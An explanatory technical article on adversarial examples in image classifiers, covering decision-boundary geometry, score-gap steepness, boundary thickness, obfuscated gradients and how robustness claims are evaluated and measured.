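# Steep gradients near decision boundaries and the limits of adversarial robustness in deep learning

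## Decision boundaries, score gaps and input gradients

A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "dog", "ship" or "truck" for a photograph. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In neural networks trained in the ordinary way, this boundary runs very close to almost every natural input, so anyone who can work out how to adjust a photograph's pixels can change its label with adjustments too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the correct label under such changes, and researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers.

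### A classifier with two pixels

Take an image with only two pixels, whose brightnesses x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two classes, A and B. The classifier computes one number per class, the score (also "logit"):

- score of A = 4x₁ + x₂
- score of B = x₁ + 5x₂

The multipliers 4, 1, 1 and 5 are the weights, which are learned in training. The classifier chooses the label with the higher score. For the image (0.8, 0.4) the scores are 3.6 and 2.8, so the label is A. To turn scores into probabilities, the classifier raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives A a probability of 0.69.

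The score gap is the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival, here 0.8. For any image labelled A, it is 3x₁ − 4x₂, and the decision boundary is the line where this equals zero. With more pixels, the line becomes a surface with one dimension fewer than the space of images. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) shows that a neural network's boundary also has one dimension fewer if the network has smooth activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) and is trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. With more classes, every pair has its own set of ties, which Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* as the inputs where the two scores are equal. The label changes at a tie only where no third class scores higher.

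The gradient of the gap with respect to the input gives the rate at which the gap changes as each pixel changes. In the example it is (3, −4), so brightening the first pixel widens the gap, and brightening the second narrows it at a faster rate. The size of this gradient, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the steepness of the gap. Training uses a different gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) changes with each weight while the images stay fixed. An attacker changes the pixels and leaves the weights fixed. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone with a copy of the network can find the input gradient with very little computation.

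The point on the boundary nearest to (0.8, 0.4) is (0.704, 0.528), at a distance of 0.16. This equals the score gap divided by its steepness, 0.8/5. The quotient is a first-order estimate of the distance, and it is exact here only because the gap is linear.

The gradient of A's probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score gap. This factor is 0.21 at p = 0.69 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a confident classifier's probability can be almost flat even where the score gap is steep. A statement about "the gradient" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the gradient is that of the probability or the score gap.

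### Norms, radii and datasets

The distance of 0.16 is in the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. In this norm the boundary in the example is only 0.114 away, because both pixels can change by the full amount at once. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second by 0.114 each lowers the gap by 0.114 × (3 + 4) ≈ 0.8.

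This matters little with two pixels but a great deal with many, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out. If a linear score has n inputs whose weights have average absolute value m, and each input may move by ε, the score can move by up to εmn. This effect grows with n, while the l∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple two-class model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after they moved every pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that hurt accuracy most. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because they are drawn in nearly pure black and white.

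Radii usually appear as fractions of 255 because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An l∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to move by up to eight of these levels, about 3% of the range: a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. For the public leaderboard RobustBench, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted thresholds that were already customary in the literature and small enough that the true class of the image should not change. Three datasets recur in this research:

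- MNIST: 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey, 28 × 28 pixels (784 values).
- CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton: 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values), in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. The customary radii are 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2.
- ImageNet, in the version for the annual competition that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*: more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The customary radius is 4/255 in l∞.

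Radii in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual l2 radius.

### The discovery of 2013

Spammers were exploiting nearby decision boundaries well before researchers turned to attacks on deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Two 2013 papers extended the finding to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

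The first was *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (published in 2013, posted online in 2017). They studied detectors that give each file a score, high for malicious and low for legitimate. Their attack starts from a malicious file and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the score, following its gradient with respect to the input, and pulls the file back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original. They tested it on malicious PDF detectors whose inputs are counts of certain keywords in the file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a PDF, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every file past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training points). An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well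 by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

The neural networks in the same experiment seemed much safer because their output, a probability, was so flat far from the boundary that the gradient search stopped after a few steps or never started. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the search, which drew the file towards regions where legitimate files are common, the attack evaded the networks as well. A route to the boundary had existed all along, but the low gradient had kept the search from finding it.

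In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in l2, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a weighting at which the label just switched. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, with brightness from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per pixel, or less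 than two brightness levels out of 255.

The changes also carried over from one network to another, though less reliably than summaries of the paper often suggest. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the adversarial examples built for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with random noise of about the same size. When the changes were enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

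These results surprised people because the networks did so well on test images. A tiny change to a photograph does not alter what it shows, so it seemed safe to assume that a network that had learned to recognize the object would give the same answer for nearly identical images, and high test accuracy appeared to confirm this. But a test set includes only one point per image and none of the points around it, and random noise almost never moves an image in the few directions that change the network's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on naturally occurring images but fail on images that are unlikely to occur naturally.

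Depth was not the cause, or at least not the only cause. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a linear classifier needed input changes of 0.062 to misclassify, hardly more than the deep network's 0.058. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14 but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

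Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share that it labels correctly at every point within ε of the image. The two are equal when ε is zero. For any larger radius there are far too many points to try one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is in general infeasible. For l2, l∞ and similar norms the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Published figures are therefore upper or lower bounds, and how to interpret them depends on which kind they are.

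Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack searches around each of the 90 and finds an adversarial example within the radius for 30 of them, so those 30 are not robust. A better attack might also succeed on some of the other 60, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second method tries to prove, for each image, that the classifier assigns the same label to every point within the radius. Such a proof is called a certificate, and one way to obtain it is to use limits on steepness, or Lipschitz bounds. If the method succeeds for 45 of the 90, robust accuracy is at least 45%. It remains unknown whether the other 15 images that the attack failed on are robust.

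Likewise, for a single image, an adversarial example at distance 0.3 shows that the boundary is at most 0.3 away, and a certificate of radius 0.1 shows that it is at least 0.1 away. A certificate guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same within that radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified, which is why certified robust accuracy counts only certified images that are also labelled correctly.

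Either bound can be far from the true value. A loose proof method fails to certify many images that are in fact robust, so the certified figure depends on the method as well as the classifier, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) argues. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, as happened with the flat networks that Biggio and colleagues first took to be robust. For this reason RobustBench excludes classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero. It tests the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues report upper bounds because certified figures are often well below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

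*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes 98 CIFAR-10 models from this leaderboard for the l∞ radius of 8/255. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Changing each pixel by at most eight brightness levels therefore makes a correct label wrong for about 18 images in 100. The true number may be higher, because 75.28% is an upper bound on accuracy under attack. The best model trained without regard to attacks labels 99.5% of clean images correctly.

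### Steep or near

The usual explanation for adversarial examples is that neural networks are too steep. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input) for each layer of AlexNet. These limits were large enough to allow small differences to grow considerably on the way through the network. The researchers noted that large limits do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out. Brau and colleagues go further and treat the large limits as the reason two nearly identical images can receive very different scores.

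A classifier can give two images very different scores and still give them the same label. Multiplying all four weights of the two-pixel classifier by ten raises the steepness from 5 to 50 and the probability of A from 0.69 to 0.9997. Every image keeps its label and the boundary stays 0.16 away, because the score gap also grows tenfold. Greater steepness brings the boundary closer only when the gap doesn't grow by the same factor. Explaining adversarial examples therefore requires showing when a steep score gap goes with a short distance to the boundary in trained networks, and what in the training, the features or the data keeps that distance short. It also requires showing whether a network could avoid the steepness, or the closeness, and still classify well.

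## Telling a steep boundary from a nearby one

Multiplying the weights of the two-pixel classifier by ten made its score gap ten times steeper, but the boundary stayed 0.16 from the image. The same holds for nonlinear classifiers, because a label depends only on which score is highest, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which one that is. Scaling the last layer of a deep network can therefore make its scores as steep as we like without changing any image's label or distance to the boundary. So a large gradient is not evidence of a nearby boundary unless something fixes the size of the scores.

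In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to describing a classifier by the Lipschitz constant of its scores. They replace the constant with class stability, the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. This measure uses only the labels, so rescaling the scores cannot affect it.

### The slope of the probability

Rescaling does change the probabilities. With two classes, the predicted class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the score gap. The derivative of p with respect to g is e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g))². Since 1 − p = e^(−g)/(1 + e^(−g)), this equals p(1 − p), and the chain rule gives the slope with respect to the pixels:

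slope of the probability = p(1 − p) × steepness of the score gap

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 on the boundary, where p is 0.5, and falls towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident. The table compares the two-pixel classifier before and after scaling. Its last row gives the width of the zone in which the probability of A rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The gap rises from −2.2 to 2.2 across this zone, so the width is 4.4 divided by the steepness.

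| | Original weights | Weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the score gap | 5 | 50 |
| l2 distance from (0.8, 0.4) to the boundary | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Probability of A at (0.8, 0.4) | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| Slope of the probability on the boundary | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Slope of the probability at (0.8, 0.4) | 1.07 | 0.017 |
| Width of the zone from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.088 |

After scaling, the probability is ten times steeper on the boundary and about 64 times flatter at the image. A plot over all possible images would show two plateaus with a cliff between them, while the original probability climbs gradually across most of the square. The familiar picture of a steep boundary shows this cliff, which reflects how confident the classifier is on either side. The attacker has to move the image by 0.16 both before and after scaling.

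Trained networks have the same profile. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to an adversarial example. The score of the new class changed almost linearly along this line (correlation above 0.9), so its probability followed the S-shaped curve of the formula. The gradient of one loss based on the probabilities averaged 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as large.

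The gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, has size (1 − p) times the steepness. This is close to zero where the classifier is confidently right, half the steepness on the boundary, and nearly the full steepness where the classifier is confidently wrong. An attack that climbs this loss from a correctly classified image therefore starts where the loss is flattest.

Steepness and nearness are still connected in one direction, because a network that is confident right next to its boundary has to be steep there. If an image has a score gap of g and the boundary is a distance r away, the gap must fall from g to zero over that distance, so its steepness must reach at least g/r somewhere on the way.

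### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, turned the width of the transition into a measure of robustness. They start from a training image a and construct an l2 adversarial example b that the network assigns to a randomly chosen other class. At 128 evenly spaced points on the line from a to b, they compute the probability of the original class minus that of the new one. Thickness is the length of the part of the line on which this difference lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many images:

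thickness = average of (length of the line from a to b) × (share of the line where α < difference < β)

They usually choose α = 0 and β = 0.75. With only two classes, this is the stretch where the probability of the original class is between 0.5 and 0.875, so a thick boundary is one where that probability changes gradually.

Yang and colleagues first trained several networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay, with the standard amount, and with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur, was also lowest without weight decay and highest with mixup. Lowering the learning rate partway through training made the boundaries thinner.

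They then turned to adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has perturbed. They kept the architecture fixed at ResNet-18 and varied the learning rate, two penalties on the weights, the length of training, and cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images, and their robust accuracy dropped less from training images to test images.

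The measure also led to a new training method, noisy mixup, which blends real images with images of random noise and gives the noise its own class. On CIFAR-10 it produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup. Accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 6.3% to 25.7% at an l∞ radius of 4/255, and from 2.0% to 11.7% at 8/255, which is still far from robust. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. Part of the gain came from the noise class alone, since adding it to ordinary mixup without blending noise into the real images gave 4.4% at 8/255.

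A serious objection to thickness as a measure of robustness is that it changes when a classifier's weights are rescaled. Yang and colleagues themselves prove that the thickness of a two-class linear classifier is a constant divided by the length of its weight vector. For their usual α and β the constant is ln 7, about 1.95, so the two-pixel classifier has a thickness of 0.39 on any line long enough to cross the whole band. Without moving the boundary, multiplying the weights by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039, and dividing them by ten increases it to 3.9 (on a line that may run beyond the range of legal pixel values).

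It is less clear how far this undermines the experiments. Weight decay and shorter training probably keep the scores small, and mixup directly trains the network to give intermediate probabilities between images, so some of the differences in thickness may be differences in scale. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with other values of α and β, other attack sizes and other datasets, but none of these checks corrected for the scale of the scores. Dividing each network's scores by their average size before measuring thickness would show how much of the pattern remains.

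Weak attacks are an unlikely explanation for the correlation, though. Large scores flatten the loss around confidently classified images and make attacks fail more often, which would make networks with thin boundaries look more robust, but Yang and colleagues found that they were less robust. Their results support treating a thin boundary as a symptom of low robustness among similarly trained networks, but don't show that making a boundary more gradual moves it further away.

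Yang and colleagues also report that thickness could distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones where distance to the boundary could not. But computing the exact distance is intractable for these networks, so they measured the distance in the direction of an attack. That can exceed the true distance by an unknown amount, so the comparison is not a fair test of distance.

A toy example from Yang and colleagues shows how a boundary can become steep and move close to the data at the same time. The data are points in 81 squares arranged like a chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between neighbouring squares and noise in 98 further dimensions. A network trained on these data learns a boundary that runs through the wide gaps. Yang and colleagues then shifted each square by 0.05 in a third dimension, choosing up or down independently at random, so no single flat cut across this dimension could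 separate the classes. But the shifts opened spaces between squares of opposite classes that were far narrower than 0.6, and the network's boundary now ran through these spaces. The boundary had to be steep for the network to classify confidently on both sides.

### How flat gradients imitate robustness

The flat regions of a model's output mislead evaluators more often than the steep region near the boundary does. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 looked safe because their output was flat far from the boundary. Defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed a few years later, turned out to work largely by producing the same flatness.

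*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) describes the procedure, which relies on a temperature, T. The network divides all its scores by T before turning them into probabilities. T is normally 1.

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Replace the label of each training image with the probabilities that this network assigns to all the classes.
3. Train a second network on these softer labels, at the same temperature.
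4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

The last step causes the flatness. During training, the network has to produce scores about 100 times larger than usual, because dividing them by 100 would otherwise leave its probabilities too even. This step removes the division, but the scores stay large. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total score size (the sum of the absolute scores) of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. The probabilities of the nine rejected digits were usually so small that the computer rounded both them and the gradient to zero.

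An attack that changes a few pixels at a time succeeded on only 0.45% of MNIST images against a network trained with defensive distillation at a temperature of 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the scores by 100 before computing the probabilities and their gradient, and used a simpler rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels for an undefended network.

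Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks use the network's class scores instead of its probabilities. They minimize the size of the change to the image plus a multiple of the amount by which the chosen wrong class still trails the highest score. The attacks succeeded on every image, both for ordinary networks and for the distilled ones that had seemed immune. For randomly chosen wrong classes, distillation raised the average l2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the change had to be nearly twice as large, though a change of 0.60 is still too small to see.

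An attack that uses the scores can still fail. The original pixel attack used the gradients of the scores, and it too fails on distilled networks because it gives equal importance to every class, including those with no chance of being predicted. Larger scores make this mistake worse. A one-step attack, which moves once along the sign of the loss gradient, also continued to fail on distilled networks even after Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature, and they could not explain why.

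Long training can unintentionally have a similar effect. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* measured boundaries with a one-step attack and found that, in networks trained far beyond their best test loss, the loss gradient vanished at more and more points away from the boundary, with many gradients computed as exactly zero. The attack became much less effective at such points unless they were reasonably close to the training data, and the paper recommends a different attack for those regions. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack could wrongly conclude that an overtrained network was robust.

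### Obfuscated gradients

Large scores shrink the gradient but leave its direction intact, so dividing the scores restores it. Other defences lose the direction as well. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for robustness without a proof against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or useless because of the defence's design. The causes were of three kinds:

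- **A step with no useful derivative.** Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row as it is, and the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from 50% to 0%.
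- **Randomness.** Another defence resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. Averaging gradients over many random choices reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when the attack had to succeed in ten runs out of ten.
- **Very long computations.** PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more likely images before classifying it. Computing a gradient through all the steps of this process is like computing one through an extremely deep network, and the result vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues again used an approximation for the gradient, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 46% to 9%.

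Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients. The seventh, Defense-GAN, still classified 55% of MNIST images correctly. The two papers without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness either had reported.

Hiding the gradient can even make a network less robust. Buckman and colleagues combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues used a stronger attack to reduce this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against an attack that worked poorly on the encoding, so it never learned to resist stronger attacks.

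### Checking a robustness claim

Some results are impossible, or nearly impossible, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five in the table below as warning signs. The sixth follows because rescaling does not change labels.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a one-step attack with a many-step attack | The single step fools more images | The longer search is probably stuck |
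| Compare attacks with and without access to the gradient | The attack without access does better | Extra information should never hurt the attacker |
| Try 100,000 or more random points within the radius | Some fool the network where the gradient attack failed | The gradient attack is missing easy examples |
| Increase the radius | The success rate hardly rises | The attack cannot use the extra room |
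| Remove the limit on the radius | Some images keep their labels | An unlimited attacker can replace the whole image |
| Divide all scores by 10, 100 or 1,000 | Accuracy under attack falls | The boundary has not moved, so the first attack was too weak |

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the second check in its inventors' own evaluation. Accuracy was 80% under direct attacks but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network.

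Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the last check on a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small steps to increase the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. With the scores at their original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores made the same attack much more effective.

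A loss that does not depend on the scale makes this check unnecessary. Croce and Hein propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly labelled image it is

DLR = −(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator by ten, so the loss stays the same. The loss is −1 when the second-highest score equals the third, and it rises to 0 at the boundary. Using the score gap itself as the loss also avoids the flat probabilities, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle still interfere with it.

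Unlike PGD with its fixed step size, Auto-PGD starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far. On 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the standard loss. Auto-PGD reduced this to 54.00%, and switching to DLR reduced it to 48.53%.

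AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses, combines four attacks whose weaknesses differ:

- Auto-PGD with the standard loss
- Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 modified images per original

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a careless choice of step size or loss cannot inflate the measured robustness. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers at recent leading conferences. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks the difference was more than ten percentage points. Some of the original evaluations were meant to follow published guidelines. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but they don't claim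 it is the strongest possible attack.

Passing the checks does not prove that the gradients are sound, either. Researchers began to treat the five warning signs as a complete test, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Such a defence can show none of the signs and still get most of its apparent robustness from gradients that mislead the attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each finished defence, with full knowledge of how it works.

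The remaining error can be large. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) took an MNIST network adversarially trained for the l∞ norm and tested it in l2 on 500 images. PGD with 10,000 random starting points left its accuracy at 87.8% at radius 1, 53.6% at radius 2 and 6.4% at radius 3. These figures would pass the radius check, because accuracy falls as the radius grows, as it should.

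The researchers' own attack exploits linearity instead of climbing a loss. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so finding the nearest point on the boundary inside one region is a manageable problem with a single solution. The attack solves it for one region, samples another near the best point found so far, and repeats this for up to 500 regions from each starting point. At a radius of 2, it reduced the network's accuracy to 3.2%, hardly better than the 0.2% of a network with no adversarial training.

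The method is slow, taking 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 starting points at a single radius. It also gained little on CIFAR-10, where the Carlini and Wagner attack did about as well. The largest overestimates came from MNIST networks trained for l∞ robustness and tested in l2.

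## Measuring the boundary around real inputs

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so measuring the distance well means finding the smallest change that alters the label. Minimum-norm attacks search for that change, rather than for any change that succeeds within a fixed radius. DeepFool, a fast and popular example, treats the model's scores as linear, steps to the boundary of this approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. An evaluator can run several attacks on one image and keep the smallest successful change.

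Bisection measures the distance to the decision boundary along a single direction. It starts from two points with different labels, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose endpoints have different labels. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the original length. Because bisection uses only labels, flat gradients don't affect it. But it doesn't measure the distance in other directions, and if the line crosses the boundary several times, it may not find the nearest crossing.

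Neither method measures how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. A CIFAR-10 image can vary in 3,072 independent directions, and the boundary might be close in one of them or in hundreds.

### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues set out to count these directions. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and compared a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. Their 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, were all ones that the networks classified correctly. For each image they proceeded as follows:

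1. Search for the smallest l2 change that causes a misclassification and keeps every pixel within its legal range.
2. Search again, but require the new change to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
3. Stop at 50 directions, because each search is expensive.
4. Draw 100 random directions from the space that the first few directions span, and bisect along each. Repeat this with more and more of the 50 directions.

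The table shows, for the two ResNet-50 networks, how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given distance in the first and tenth directions. (Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, which give these counts when divided by each network's clean accuracy.)

| l2 distance | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
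| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the standard network, the median distance to the decision boundary in the nearest direction is a little over 0.1. A change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image would move each colour value by less than half a brightness level. Adversarial training raises the median to between 0.5 and 1.

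The distance to the boundary also grows slowly from one direction to the next. Even the fiftieth perpendicular change is too small to notice in the standard network, while changes become visible at around the twentieth in the adversarially trained one. The length of a change is only a rough guide to how visible it is. One change of length 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, but a horse was still clearly recognizable after a change of length 1.2.

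The decision boundary was at nearly the same distance from real inputs in the two standard networks, despite their different architectures. Among the adversarially trained networks, the boundary was further away for the WideResNet, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between standard and adversarial training.

The boundary must bend or come in several pieces to produce 50 such directions, unless the early searches missed the nearest point by a wide margin. If a boundary is flat, any line perpendicular to the shortest path to it runs parallel to the boundary and never meets it. An image in a ten-class problem has nine rival classes, so nine flat boundaries would allow at most nine directions if each search found the exact nearest point.

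Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions. They reject Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated points, as well as the idea that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. The random directions support this conclusion, since the distance to the boundary along them also grew slowly and smoothly as the space gained dimensions. But the averages leave out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the legal pixel range. In some spaces this removed up to 60% of the directions for the standard network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The missing distances were probably among the longer ones, so the averages may understate how far away the boundary is between the 50 directions.

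The boundary is close in fewer directions on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At an l2 distance of 2, the search reached the boundary of a standard MNIST network for 98% of images in the first direction, 81% in the second, 51% in the third and only 15% in the fifth. On CIFAR-10, at a distance where the search also reached the boundary for 98% of images in the first direction, it still did so for 92% in the fifth. Paiton and colleagues describe the two datasets as largely consistent, but a boundary close in three or four directions is very different from one close in 50. Pixel limits may explain part of the difference, because most MNIST pixels are already fully black or white and can change only one way.

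The search greedily takes the nearest remaining direction at each step, which may not produce the closest 50-dimensional space overall. The solver can also miss the nearest point. Both faults make distances look longer than they are, so they don't weaken the finding that the boundary is close. They matter more when comparing networks, because a solver that does worse on one network makes that network look more robust. The search stopped at 50 directions on CIFAR-10, so the total number is unknown.

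Two earlier studies that counted adversarial directions, from 2017 and 2018, had a more basic problem. They chose perpendicular directions and then clipped the resulting images to the legal pixel range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated both procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still perpendicular after clipping.

### How the distance changes during training

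Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) found in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that training mostly moves the boundary closer to the images. They trained small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs in the same format. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they used DeepFool to estimate the average distance between the boundary and 1,000 randomly chosen images.

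The boundary was very close to the images before training and jumped away from them in the first epoch. It then moved back towards them for the rest of the 40 epochs shown for Fashion-MNIST, quickly at first and more slowly later. Test error fell over the same period. Training images and test images were about equally far from the boundary, so training hadn't left extra distance around the examples the network had learned from.

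Mickisch and colleagues could not explain the decline, but they argue against two possible causes. Overfitting would have raised the test error, which was still falling. The networks also seemed large enough to keep the boundary far from the inputs, because the same architectures did so under adversarial training. This second argument is weaker, since a network might keep that distance only by giving up some accuracy.

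A fault in DeepFool is unlikely to have caused the decline in measured distances. Mickisch and colleagues describe running it on the network's output probabilities, which flatten as the network becomes more confident. DeepFool treats the function as linear, so it takes steps that are too long where the function is flat. That error should have made the distances look longer late in training.

When adversarial training replaced half of each batch with attacked images, the average distance to the decision boundary fell only slightly on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the l∞ distance rose steadily, and the l2 distance was nearly twice that of the standard network. Mickisch and colleagues interpret the l2 result as evidence that training against l∞ attacks can also protect against l2 attacks. This result warrants caution because Croce, Rauber and Hein found that gradient attacks overestimated robustness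 the most for MNIST networks trained for l∞ robustness and tested in l2.

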